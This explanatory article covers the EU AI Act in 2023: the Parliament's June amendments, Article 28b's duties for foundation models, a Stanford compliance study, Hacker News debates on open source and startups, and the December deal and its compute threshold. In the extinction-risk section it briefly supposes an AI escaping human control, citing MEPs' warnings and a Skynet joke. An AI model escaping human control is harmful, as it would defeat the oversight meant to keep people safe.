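# Hacker News on the EU AI Act in 2023: the Parliament vote in June and the political agreement in December

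## What the Parliament voted for on 14 June 2023

The AI Act is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and it has been in force since 1 August 2024. Its main features took shape in 2023. On 14 June the European Parliament adopted its position, a long set of amendments to the Commission's proposal, and on 8 December negotiators reached a political agreement on a common text. Both events prompted users of Hacker News, an online forum popular with programmers and startup founders, to argue over how the law would affect open-source software, small European companies and everyday uses of AI.

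### The forum

Y Combinator, a Californian firm that invests in very young companies, runs Hacker News, which its co-founder Paul Graham launched in 2007. Users submit links and give them points by upvoting them. Comments appear underneath, with each reply indented below the comment it answers. According to the Hacker News FAQ, the basic ranking formula divides a story's points by a power of the time since its submission, and comments rank in the same way. Stories have no downvote button, but user flags, moderators' decisions and software that demotes overheated discussions also affect their rank. *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013), an outside analysis of the formula, found a heavy penalty for any post with at least 40 comments and more comments than upvotes. The details may have changed since, but a quarrelsome thread can still fall in rank while the argument continues. Points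 are therefore a poor measure of opinion, since they show that readers thought a link worth seeing, not that they agreed with the law or its critics.

Many Hacker News readers build software for a living, publish code under open licences or hope to found a company. The Parliament's text would have applied to them outside Europe too, because its rules for providers (those who develop an AI system or model and put it on the market) applied wherever the provider was based. A founder in San Francisco with customers in Lyon would have had the same duties as a competitor in Berlin.

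### How the EU makes a regulation

The Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure* describes how most EU laws are made. The Commission proposes a law, which the Parliament, elected by citizens, and the Council, made up of national ministers, negotiate and adopt jointly. The Parliament and the Council each settle their own position first. Their representatives then meet with the Commission behind closed doors, in talks called a trilogue, to agree on one text, and both institutions vote on the result.

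The Council takes that vote by qualified majority. At least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must be in favour, according to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*. No single government could therefore veto the AI Act. A regulation also applies directly in every member state, without the national laws that a directive requires.

The Council settled its position on the AI Act on 6 December 2022, according to European Sources Online. In May 2023, two parliamentary committees approved a draft by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*. On 14 June, the full Parliament voted 499 to 28 in favour, with 93 abstentions, and sent the file back to committee for negotiation. The first trilogue took place that evening, according to *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward*,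 a report from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP).

The June vote therefore set the Parliament's negotiating position. Final votes on the negotiated law came only in March and May 2024, and the European Parliament (2024) recorded in a footnote to its March position that the new text replaced the June 2023 amendments. Those amendments were never binding, but they show what the Parliament wanted and what a commenter could have looked up on the day of the vote.

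### Four levels of risk

The Parliament kept the Commission's design, which set stricter rules for more dangerous uses of AI. Its adopted text, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), banned some practices outright, including social scoring. Social scoring means rating people by their behaviour or personality, where a bad score leads to unfair treatment. The Commission had proposed banning it only for public authorities and those acting for them, but the Parliament extended the ban to private companies.

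The tier below the bans was high-risk systems. These were either safety components of certain products that already needed an outside safety check, or systems for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as filtering job applications. The Parliament added a condition that Annex III systems counted as high-risk only if they posed a significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights (or, for some infrastructure, to the environment). A provider that thought its system did not pose such a risk could notify the national authority, which then had three months to object. A provider that misjudged the risk and launched before the three months were up could be fined. High-risk systems had to meet standards on subjects such as data quality and human oversight, and they needed a check against the law's requirements, called a conformity assessment, before going on sale. Outside product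 safety, the provider could usually carry out that assessment itself.

Customer-service chatbots fell into the next risk level down. Their providers had to make sure that people knew they were dealing with a machine, unless this was obvious, and had few other obligations.

All other AI systems, such as email spam filters, carried almost no new duties. The Parliament wrote six general principles for all AI, including human oversight and fairness, and told everyone within the law's scope to make their "best efforts" to follow them. But for ordinary systems, it said companies could apply the principles "without creating new obligations under this Regulation". The exception was Article 4b, which required the providers of any AI system, and the organisations using it (deployers), to give their staff a sufficient understanding of AI.

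### Separate rules for foundation models

Classifying AI by use is difficult when the same large language model can write poems, sort job applications or answer an insurer's customers. The Parliament therefore added rules for the models themselves. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023), a law firm's commentary, called this perhaps the most significant change from the Commission's and Council's drafts.

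Article 3 defined a foundation model as an AI model that was "trained on broad data at scale", was meant to produce general rather than specialised output, and could be adapted to many different tasks. The Parliament excluded simpler models that could not be adapted so widely. It set no threshold for computing power, number of users or company size, so a ten-person startup that trained a general model fell under the same article as OpenAI.

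That article was 28b. Before putting a foundation model on the market, its provider had to:

- identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained;
- use only datasets under suitable governance, with checks on their sources and on possible bias;
- reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability (how far people can understand the model's workings), corrigibility (how far they can correct it), safety and cybersecurity, and test for them;
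- work to cut energy use, once technical standards for this existed, and make consumption measurable;
- write technical documentation and usable instructions for companies building on the model, and keep the documentation available to authorities for ten years;
- run a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database.

The article required "appropriate" levels, and providers were to work to the generally acknowledged state of the art. Several of these requirements look impossible if read as absolutes, because no developer in 2023 could fully explain what went on inside a large model. How strict the requirements would have been in practice depended on technical standards that nobody had yet written.

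Providers of models behind generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, also had to follow the rule on chatbot notices, train the model with adequate safeguards against output that breaks EU law, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material in the training data.

The new duties did not make foundation models high-risk systems, although Article 28b was in the part of the text about such systems. In recital 60g (recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law), the Parliament wrote that the duties "do not amount to considering foundation models as high risk AI systems". Unlike the rules for high-risk systems, Article 28b did not require a conformity assessment or a CE marking label. The Parliament explained in recital 60h that expertise in assessing foundation models was lacking and outside auditing methods were still immature. It pointed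 to testing by the developers, with independent evaluators where suitable.

### The open-source exemption and its limit

Article 2(5e) exempted AI components under free and open-source licences from the law, with two exceptions. The first was for components that a provider put on the market as part of a high-risk system or a system subject to the bans or the transparency rules. A volunteer who published an image-processing library had no obligations under the law, even if a hospital supplier later built it into a diagnostic device. In recital 12c, the Parliament wrote that developers of free and open-source components should not have to meet requirements aimed at the companies using them, though it encouraged the developers to publish documentation.

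The second exception read, "This exemption shall not apply to foundation models as defined in Art 3." The duties in Article 28b also applied whether the provider sold the model as a service or released it under an open-source licence. A group that trained a general language model and gave away the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) therefore had to do the risk analysis, the documentation and the registration.

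Article 28b probably covered open-source models uploaded for free, since it expressly named open-source licences, but the Parliament could have drafted this more clearly. The article applied to models that a provider made available "on the market" or put into service. Under recital 12b, posting open-source AI components on a public repository should not count as placing them on the market unless there was commercial activity around them, such as charging for technical support. A lawyer for a non-profit project could therefore have argued that a free upload fell outside article 28b, although a recital cannot override an article.

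Parliament could also have publicized the exclusion of foundation models better. Its summary of the vote, likewise titled *Artificial Intelligence Act*, listed the new exemptions for research and open-source AI components but omitted this exclusion. Anyone relying on that page would have believed that all open-source AI was exempt, when the exemption didn't cover the models that mattered most in 2023.

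### Fines

The Parliament raised the highest of the maximum fines in the Commission's proposal and cut most of the others. For a company, each maximum was a fixed sum or a percentage of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher.

| Breach | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited practice | €30 million or 6% | €40 million or 7% |
| Data rules for high-risk systems | €30 million or 6% | €20 million or 4% |
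| Duty to make high-risk systems transparent to deployers | €20 million or 4% | €20 million or 4% |
| Any other duty (in the Parliament's text, also those for foundation models) | €20 million or 4% | €10 million or 2% |
| Incorrect or misleading information to authorities | €10 million or 2% | €5 million or 1% |

Because the maximum fine was €10 million or 2% of turnover, whichever was higher, the limit for any company with a turnover below €500 million was €10 million, which could be many times a startup's yearly revenue. But the European Parliament text required authorities to consider the provider's size, the gravity of the breach and whether it was deliberate, and allowed them to issue a warning or an order instead of a fine, so a €10 million fine for a three-person company was legally possible but very unlikely.

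### An example: the insurer's chatbot

Suppose an insurer wants a chatbot to guide new customers through signing up. It pays for access to a large language model over the internet, rather than training its own, and builds the chatbot on top.

The model's provider had to meet every obligation in Article 28b, including the three extra ones for generative AI, even if no insurer became a customer. For the insurer, the documentation and instructions mattered most. In recital 60f, the Parliament expected the provider to keep cooperating for as long as it supplied the service, unless it gave the insurer enough information, or restricted the service enough, for the insurer to comply alone.

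The insurer was both the provider and the deployer of the chatbot. If the chatbot only explained policies and filled in forms, the insurer just had to tell customers that they were talking to an AI system and train the staff who worked with it. The extra duties for generative AI also applied to any provider that "specialised" a foundation model into a generative system, but the Parliament did not define the word. Retraining the model on the insurer's own customer conversations would probably have counted, while giving it a page of written instructions might not have.

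Stricter rules would have applied to a chatbot that helps to decide who gets cover, because the Parliament had added systems that decide or materially influence eligibility for health and life insurance to the high-risk list. A health insurer would have needed a conformity assessment and a CE marking before launch, unless it could show that its system posed no significant risk. As deployer, it would also have had to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use, put trained people in charge of oversight, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. It would have had to tell applicants that a high-risk system was involved, and anyone seriously affected by a decision could have asked for an explanation of the system's part in it. The model's provider would not have become the provider of a high-risk system, but it would have had to give the insurer the technical information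 and help needed to comply. A car insurer running the same software would still have had only the short list of duties, as long as its chatbot did not also score customers' credit, because the new entry covered only health and life insurance.

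## The June 2023 thread: open source, startups and risk

Within days of the vote, a Hacker News user posted a link titled "Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the EU AI Act?" The thread drew 72 points and 74 comments. Because it had more comments than points, it may have triggered the site's penalty for heated threads and dropped down the front page early.

The link led to a study that four Stanford University researchers published on 15 June, the day after the vote. The study's page now has "Draft" before "EU AI Act", but the forum headline lacked it. Anyone who read only the headline could have concluded that AI companies were already breaking a European law that did not yet exist.

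### What the Stanford researchers measured

*Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) identified 22 requirements for foundation model providers in the Parliament's text. It scored ten providers, using each one's flagship model, on the 12 requirements that outsiders could check from public information. Of those 12, three concerned training data, two computing resources, four the model itself and three its deployment.

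The researchers scored each requirement from 0 to 4, for a maximum total of 48. They wrote the scales themselves because the Parliament had set out duties without explaining how to measure them. The two lead authors each scored every provider independently, and then all four authors settled the final marks. The two lead authors agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement).

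No provider came close to full marks. The open model BLOOM, from Hugging Face and the BigScience research project, scored highest, with 36. According to DailyAI's *Stanford study tests foundational AI model compliance against the EU AI Act*, OpenAI scored 25, Anthropic 7 and the German company Aleph Alpha 5. Jurassic-2, from AI21 Labs, also scored below 10, according to Techzine's *Research*.

Most of the low marks fell in four areas:

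- **Copyright:** few providers disclosed anything about the copyright status of their training data.
- **Energy:** providers reported energy use and emissions inconsistently, and experts disagreed about how to measure them.
- **Risk reduction:** many providers listed risks, but relatively few described what they had done about them or whether it worked. None explained why the remaining risks could not be reduced, as the Parliament wanted.
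- **Testing:** providers rarely measured how their models coped with deliberate misuse, and the field had few agreed standards for doing so.

A low score showed only that a company had published little. Anthropic, for example, might have done a thorough risk analysis without publishing it. But the study also left out some of the most demanding requirements, such as the quality management system and the "appropriate levels" of safety and interpretability, because outsiders could not assess them. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that their scores therefore understated how hard full compliance would be.

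The researchers were still optimistic that many providers could reach the high 30s or 40s with plausible changes. They pointed out that taking the better of OpenAI's and BLOOM's marks on each requirement gave 42. But that calculation combines a closed model with an open one. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can control how customers use it, while a project that gives its model away can publish everything about how it was made but has little control over its use afterwards. A single provider might therefore have found 42 harder to reach than the calculation suggests.

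### Did open-source models need a licence?

The thread's argument about open source began when a user called Simon321 quoted *EU AI Act To Target US Open Source Software* (2023), which the blog Technomancers had published on 13 May about the draft that had just passed in committee. According to the post, developers would need a licence before making a generative model available in Europe, and GitHub, where many programmers share code, would be liable for hosting unlicensed models.

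The post was right about one important thing. Open-source foundation models were not exempt, and the Parliament kept that exclusion in the text it adopted in June. Most of the rest was wrong or exaggerated:

- **Licences.** A provider had to meet the requirements in Article 28b and register its model before release, but it did not need an authority's permission. Registration could still have delayed a release, particularly for a volunteer group with nobody to write the documentation.
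- **Access over the internet.** The post also claimed that the law would ban American companies from offering their models through an API, the interface that lets other software use a model remotely. In recital 60f of the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Parliament instead explained how providers of such services should cooperate with their customers, which would make no sense if the services were illegal.
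- **Fines.** The post gave the maximum as €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue. The adopted text set half of that for breaches of the foundation model rules.
- **American targets.** The rules applied to providers wherever they were based. The post quoted the phrase "intended to be used in the Union" to show how far the law would reach, but the Parliament had added the word "intended" to the Commission's version, which narrowed it.

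The claim about GitHub was mostly wrong too. In recital 12, the Parliament kept the EU's existing liability rules for online intermediaries. Under those rules, a host is not normally liable for what its users upload unless it knows the material is illegal and fails to remove it. GitHub might have had to take down an unlawful model after a complaint, but it would not have had to inspect every upload.

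Another user, supermatt, replied to Simon321 that all the duties concerned high-risk systems. This was also wrong. The study they were discussing covered 22 requirements for foundation models, and Daniel Zhang, who co-wrote it, told Tech Brew (2023) that the Parliament's text was "the only version so far that has specific separate requirements for foundation model providers". Supermatt's claim fits the Commission's original proposal better. The heaviest procedures, such as the conformity assessment, did apply only to high-risk systems.

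The most accurate comment came from hdkrgr, who separated the rules for high-risk systems from those for foundation models and said that ordinary open-source projects fell outside both. That matches Article 2(5e) if "ordinary" excludes general-purpose language models.

Baldur Bjarnason, who writes about the software industry, had made a longer case against the panic in an essay on softwarecrisis.dev. He went through the amended draft and correctly rejected the claims that it banned open-source models, hosting, API access or fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model to a task). But he misread the sentence that excluded foundation models from the open-source exemption. His copy of the draft had two paragraphs numbered 5d, one about research before release and the other about open-source components, and he took the exclusion to mean that developers had to follow the rules while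 still building a foundation model. It plainly meant that an open licence did not exempt a foundation model from the law. This is easier to see in the Parliament's final version, which numbers the two paragraphs 5d and 5e.

Bjarnason also said that a model fine-tuned for a special purpose would not count as a foundation model. This was a fair reading of recital 60g for a narrow tool, but a startup that fine-tuned someone else's model into a writing assistant would probably still have had the extra duties for generative AI.

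His best argument was that the law would be harder on closed models than on open ones. He argued that OpenAI and Google did not want to reveal their training data because so much of it belonged to other people. Open projects, he said, had no such secret. The Stanford scores support this. EleutherAI, a group that releases its models openly, got 19 out of 20 for data and computing resources, while OpenAI had declined to describe how it built GPT-4's dataset. Google's closed PaLM 2 model did much better on deployment, with 11 out of 12.

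Bjarnason exaggerated when he suggested that the documentation tools from Hugging Face and AI ethics researchers would make compliance "as good as automatic" for open models. Hugging Face's own model, BLOOM, got only three quarters of the available marks on the easier half of the requirements.

Some open-source advocates were also uneasy. On the day of the vote, Creative Commons (2023), the non-profit behind a widely used family of open licences, supported the law's overall aims but listed free and open-source software among the areas where it saw problems. Karen Melchior, a Danish member of the Parliament, was more optimistic. In the debate the day before, recorded in the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023), Melchior said that open-source developers would have room to experiment "without being buried in paperwork". This was true of most such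 developers, but not of those training general models.

### Would the law cripple European startups?

Another complaint in the thread was that Europeans would "cripple their AI industry". The reasoning was that compliance costs favour large firms, which already have lawyers. A technical file also takes about the same work whether a model has a hundred customers or a hundred million, so a small company spends a larger share of its income on it.

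The Parliament's text gave this argument some support. It defined "large training runs" as those needing computing power above a very high threshold, but did not use that threshold to decide which foundation models had duties. Axel Voss, who drafted the Legal Affairs Committee's opinion on the law, told the European Parliament that complying with digital laws was expensive for small companies and startups, and they needed more exemptions. Eugen Jurzyca, a Slovak member, wrote that British AI regulation cost a tenth as much as the EU's. He gave no source for the figure, and it is hard to see how anyone could have calculated it before the EU had agreed its rules.

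The Stanford study offers better evidence. Aleph Alpha, one of the few European companies training large language models, scored lowest and was much further from compliance than OpenAI. Bommasani and colleagues believed that many of the improvements would take little work compared with building and running a foundation model. This is convincing for a requirement like summarizing test results, but less so for the requirements they could not score.

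Most startups, though, were paying for access to someone else's foundation model or adapting an open one, and would have had few duties unless their product was high-risk. They even stood to gain from the rules, because the model's provider would have had to give them documentation that OpenAI and Google were then withholding. The Parliament also required every country to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies test a system under an authority's supervision before launch. If a large supplier imposed unfair terms on a small company for parts of a high-risk system, those terms would not bind the small company.

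"Cripple" was therefore much too strong a word for the industry as a whole. The worry was reasonable for startups training their own general models and for those selling high-risk products such as hiring software.

A user called mrtksn asked for a specific example instead of general warnings. One that came up was genetically modified crops, which European farmers hardly grow. The crops did do badly in Europe under strict rules, but they are a poor guide to the AI Act. The EU has to approve each crop before anyone can grow it, and many European consumers and governments opposed them anyway. The Parliament's text did not require such approval for foundation models, and Europeans were already using ChatGPT in large numbers.

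Defenders of the law also cited the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which they said authorities had enforced leniently. The AI Act likewise allowed warnings in place of fines, which could give a founder some comfort. But regulators don't have to be lenient, and an investor or a large customer may insist on full compliance whatever the authorities do. The Parliament also wanted enforcement to differ from the GDPR's. Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two members who steered the law through it, said that the AI Act's system of supervision should avoid "some of the mistakes we have done with GDPR".

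### Dangerous uses or software in general?

Supporters of the AI Act usually described it as a law about risky uses. Users in the thread disagreed over whether it amounted to licensing software, over the list of high-risk uses, and over why a law about risk should deal with energy.

Even providers of high-risk systems usually did the assessment themselves, so "licensing" was the wrong word for nearly everything in the text. The main exceptions outside product safety concerned biometrics. Providers needed outside approval for systems that identify people at a distance, or that infer personal characteristics or emotions from their bodies, where the law did not ban them altogether. Recital 64 required an outside body to be involved in assessing these systems.

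A programmer could still have worried about how much software counted as AI. The Parliament defined an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, which sounds like a lot of software. In recital 6, it tried to narrow the definition by citing learning, reasoning and modelling as features that distinguish AI from simpler programs. The text added almost no new duties for systems that met the definition but had no risky purpose.

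The best evidence for the law's defenders was its list of high-risk uses, which covered decisions that can change someone's life, such as who gets a job or a loan. Marcel Kolaja, a Czech member, told the European Parliament that the list would also include software for watching students during exams, because a malfunction could ruin a career. Some members thought the rules were too weak. Kateřina Konečná, also Czech, objected that systems for choosing or dismissing workers would not automatically count as high-risk, because the Parliament had added a condition that they must pose a significant risk of harm.

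The foundation model rules applied regardless of use. Under Article 28b, the provider of a model used only to write poems had the same duties as the provider of one used in a medical service. Barry Andrews, an Irish member, said in the debate that the law should focus on "the intended use of the technology and not on the technology itself". Article 28b did not do that, so the critics had a point. The Parliament's justification, in recital 60g, was that companies building on a foundation model cannot control how its provider developed it. If the training data is badly biased, for example, an insurer or a hospital using the model can do little about it. That is a good reason to require documentation and testing from the provider, but it does not show that every small model needed the full list of duties.

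Energy reporting fits the idea of dangerous uses least well, because a data centre uses the same electricity for a harmless request as for a harmful one. But the Parliament had added the environment to what the law was supposed to protect, alongside health, safety and fundamental rights. It admitted in recital 87a that reliable information about AI's energy use was limited, and in recital 46a it asked the Commission to develop a common measurement method.

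### Who had to approve the law

Some comments were wrong about the procedure. One claim was that the Council had to agree unanimously, but a qualified majority was enough under the "ordinary legislative procedure". That term appears on the first page of the text the European Parliament adopted, so readers could have checked this on the day.

Another claim was that each member state would then have to pass the law itself, which is true of directives but not of regulations such as the AI Act. Member states had practical work to do, such as setting up authorities and sandboxes, but their parliaments could not reject or soften the law.

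### Extinction risk

The possibility that AI could wipe out humanity came up in the thread only in a joke about Skynet, the computer system that tries to do so in the *Terminator* films. Several speakers in the Parliament had taken it more seriously on 13 June, although the sharpest division that day was over facial recognition in public places, as Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying* reported.

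Brando Benifei, who led the work on the law with Tudorache, opened the debate in the European Parliament by mentioning the warnings about human extinction. He said that they often came from the big technology companies themselves, and that Europe had meanwhile worked on risks that already existed.

Alexandra Geese, a German Green, took the warnings as a reason to regulate. Geese said that half of all AI researchers had put the chance of AI causing extinction at 10% in a 2022 survey, and asked who would board a plane with those odds of crashing. The survey represents only the researchers who answered it, and they were guessing without past cases to judge from, whereas engineers know a great deal about why planes crash. Geese's own example of what the law should tackle was a more immediate problem, floods of convincing disinformation.

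Andrews cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who had called AI an existential threat, but added that people had created nuclear weapons and committed genocide without AI. Elżbieta Kruk, a Polish member, warned against losing control of civilisation.

Little of this appeared in the rules. Article 28b did not mention extinction, but it required providers to reduce foreseeable risks to health and safety and to build models that people could correct, which might have helped with a model that escaped human control.

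## The December 2023 agreement and its reception

After the June vote, the Parliament's rules for foundation models met opposition. Open-source developers wanted lighter duties for models they gave away, and in the autumn the governments of France, Germany and Italy pressed for self-regulation instead of binding rules. The agreement of 8 December kept the rules but made them much lighter for most models.

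### What open-source developers asked for

In the summer of 2023, GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, EleutherAI and two other organisations published a joint paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They liked the Parliament's exemption for open-source components but objected to its exclusion of foundation models. They wrote that several hundred open models already met the Parliament's definition of a foundation model.

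Their objections to Article 28b were mostly practical. They called the quality management system the biggest obstacle, because it normally assumes a finished product and staff who know the law, and a typical volunteer project has neither. Projects that train on borrowed supercomputers cannot measure their energy use accurately, because only the machines' operator can. It was also unclear who would keep the documentation for ten years if a group was not a legal entity. EleutherAI itself had been an informal group of volunteers for nearly three years.

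The signatories also worried that developers might have to hire independent auditors. This objection was weaker, because the Parliament had mentioned independent experts only as an example of a suitable method.

They proposed only a partial exemption. Every foundation model would still have had to meet the requirements on risk assessment, data governance and documentation, along with the extra ones for generative AI. Quality management, registration, energy and performance requirements would have applied only to models that were commercial or above a threshold that a new EU AI Office would set and review. The negotiators also agreed on two levels of requirements, but divided them differently.

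### Should the law regulate models or uses?

France and Germany said the rules would unnecessarily handicap local companies such as Aleph Alpha and the Paris startup Mistral, according to Fortune (2023). In November they and Italy agreed on a joint position favouring self-regulation through codes of conduct. Cédric O, a former French state secretary for digital affairs, lobbied for Mistral and argued that the AI Act could kill the company.

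Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argued that the law should regulate what people build on language models rather than the models themselves. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," he said in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted on 16 November. Mensch saw a language model as a more abstract way of programming a computer and compared it to the programming language C, which governments allow even though they ban malware written in it.

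This fits the Commission's original proposal, which covered only systems and their uses. It also reflects a difficulty for developers who publish a model's weights, since they cannot know what others will do with them.

The comparison with C is weak, though. A person has to know how to program to write harmful code in C, but a language model can write it for someone who doesn't. The model's developer also influences how readily it does so through the choice of training data and fine-tuning.

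Some problems also start in the model and reach the user through an application. EleutherAI and the other signatories gave the example of Lensa, an app that turned people's photos into glamorous portraits but produced sexualised images of women. Lensa used Stable Diffusion, an open image model, and a reporter traced the behaviour to images in the model's training data. A law that regulated only uses could have punished Lensa's maker, which had not chosen those images. The reporter could find them only because the dataset was public, so the example supports openness as much as regulation.

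Without duties for model developers, the companies building on their models, many of them small, would have had to do the compliance work. Self-regulation had given those companies little help, as the low Stanford scores had shown.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected that negotiators had added the model rules late. Marcus replied in *Meta’s Chief AI Officer is lying about the EU AI Act* that such rules first appeared in May 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. France held the Council's rotating presidency that May. Spain, which held it in late 2023, wanted stronger oversight of models, according to *The AI Act moves closer to approval*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

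The supporters made the stronger case on whether developers should have any duties. But their reasons apply much more strongly to a model used in thousands of products than to one that a few researchers download, which is why the size of the model became so important in the negotiations.

### What the negotiators agreed

The final round of talks lasted 37 hours, according to *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (Breton, 2023). Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the law, announced a "two-tier approach" that night. It would set transparency requirements for all general-purpose AI models (the term that replaced "foundation models") and stronger requirements for powerful models that could pose systemic risks.

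The European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* listed the extra duties as managing risks, monitoring serious incidents, evaluating the model and testing it against deliberate attacks. Developers, researchers, civil society groups and others would work out the details with the Commission in codes of practice. The agreement kept the idea of codes from the three governments' proposal but backed them with binding duties.

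An Associated Press report carried by Michigan Public (2023) added that every model developer would have to write technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and give details of the training content. *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT* (Deutsch, 2023) misleadingly described the deal as limiting how ChatGPT could operate. The announced duties for models mainly concerned disclosure, testing and risk management, and included no list of tasks that ChatGPT could no longer do.

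Nobody could check the full wording in December because officials still had to draft the text. The negotiators had settled the last open questions only "at a 'principles' level", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU’s Political Agreement on the AI Act* (2023).

| Subject | Official announcements, December 2023 | Law as adopted in 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All general-purpose models | Transparency, including for companies that build on the model | Technical documentation, information for those companies, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content |
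| Models with systemic risk | Risk management, incident monitoring, evaluation and adversarial testing | The same, plus cybersecurity |
| Threshold for systemic risk | No figure | More than 10^25 training operations, though the Commission can also designate smaller models |
| Open-source models | No mention | Fewer duties, unless the model poses systemic risk |
| Maximum fine for incorrect information | €7.5 million or 1.5% of turnover | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover |

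The later text also required little disclosure to the public. *Foundation Models and the EU AI Act*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, counted 31 requirements for model developers. Of these, 87% were disclosures, but only one required public disclosure. Most of the information would go to authorities or business customers, so outside researchers would still depend heavily on what developers chose to publish.

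### How large is 10^25?

On 7 December, before the deal was complete, Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a report by the news site Euractiv, which had seen a compromise document. Under this document, any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) would automatically count as posing systemic risk.

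Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token, a word or part of a word in the training data. Roughly two of the six go into making a prediction and four into working out how to correct it. A model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 operations

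Training the largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, took about a twelfth of the limit of 10^25 operations. A model of the same size would have needed about 24 trillion training tokens to reach the limit.

The threshold was thus far above what most startups and volunteer groups could afford in 2023. It was also a poor measure of ability. On the day of the deal, Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B with nothing but a download link, according to VentureBeat's *The EU AI Act passed, but Mistral parties on*. The model matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on many benchmarks, according to Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023). It has several "expert" parts and uses only about 13 billion parameters for each token, so it would have needed training on roughly 130 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The Verfassungsblog article cited Mixtral as evidence that the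 law lacked basic safety standards for capable models below the threshold.

Counting operations has an advantage because a developer can estimate the total before training starts, while methods for measuring a model's abilities were still uncertain. The compromise document also let the AI Office classify a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including its number of business users. In the final law, a developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no such risk.

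Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, compared the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations with the one in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which was ten times higher. The order required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations and share their test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the American threshold was 10^23, a hundredth of the EU's. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

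### The open-source exemption

Open-source developers got better terms in December than they had asked for in the summer, when EleutherAI, GitHub and the others had been willing to accept documentation and risk assessment for every model. The final law exempted developers of most open models from writing technical documentation and informing companies that build on the models. They still needed a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

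The exemption did not cover open models with systemic risk, and it did not cover every model that people called open. The Decoder's *Leaked EU AI Act has good news for open source AI* quoted the draft's description of licences under which users can "freely access, use, modify and redistribute" a model. It was doubtful whether Llama 2 or BLOOM, the top scorer in the Stanford study, qualified, because Llama 2's licence required the very largest companies to seek Meta's permission and BLOOM's prohibited certain harmful uses.

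A company that built an open model into a high-risk product still had to meet the rules for that product. In *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023), Open Future described the agreement as a mix of the Council's and the Parliament's positions, which helps explain why the treatment of open source was hard to follow.

### The fines

The maximum fine in most headlines, €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, applied only to banned uses of AI. For most other breaches, including breaches of the foundation model rules, the maximum was €15 million or 3%. The result was mixed for companies, because the Parliament had wanted a slightly higher fixed sum for banned uses but lower fines for breaches of the foundation model rules.

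The Commission promised "more proportionate caps" for small companies without giving figures. In the final law, the maximum fine for a small company is usually a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower. A startup with a turnover of €2 million that sells hiring software and breaks the high-risk rules can therefore be fined up to €60,000 rather than €15 million. For providers of general-purpose models, who are fined under a separate article, the maximum is the higher amount even if the company is small.

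### A launchpad or a brake?

The comments on two Hacker News threads about the deal, "E.U. Agrees on Artificial Intelligence Rules with Landmark New Law" and "EU strikes deal to regulate ChatGPT, AI tech", were not accessible, so the reactions below come from elsewhere.

Breton called the law "a launchpad for EU startups and researchers", mainly because it would give them legal certainty. The agreement did give them some help, including regulatory sandboxes, the chance to test high-risk systems in real-world conditions, and information from the developers of the models they used. The promise of legal certainty was stranger, because the full text did not exist that night.

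Days later, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, was much less enthusiastic. Google News listed a Financial Times article headlined "EU's new AI Act risks hampering innovation, warns Emmanuel Macron". Macron had nominated Breton to the Commission, so they were not natural opponents, and they were partly talking about different companies. Breton's argument was strongest for startups that bought or adapted other people's models, while Macron's government had spent the autumn defending Mistral, which trained its own.

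Mistral announced a large funding round within days of the deal, so the rules had not deterred its investors. This did not settle whether the rules would deter investment more broadly, because Mistral's models were well below the threshold and its investors had probably decided before the negotiations ended.

Consumer and civil rights groups thought the law too weak. Amnesty International said the EU had "greenlighted dystopian digital surveillance", and the consumer organisation BEUC called the result "underwhelming", according to ANSA's *EU reaches historic agreement for world's first AI rules* (2023). European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, objected that the EU was legalising live facial recognition in public spaces for the first time, though only for a few purposes, as Meyer (2023) reported in Fortune. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023), in *Statement on the AI Act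 Trilogue Results*, criticised the treatment of foundation models and open source but welcomed the deal as a sign that the EU could still regulate technology.

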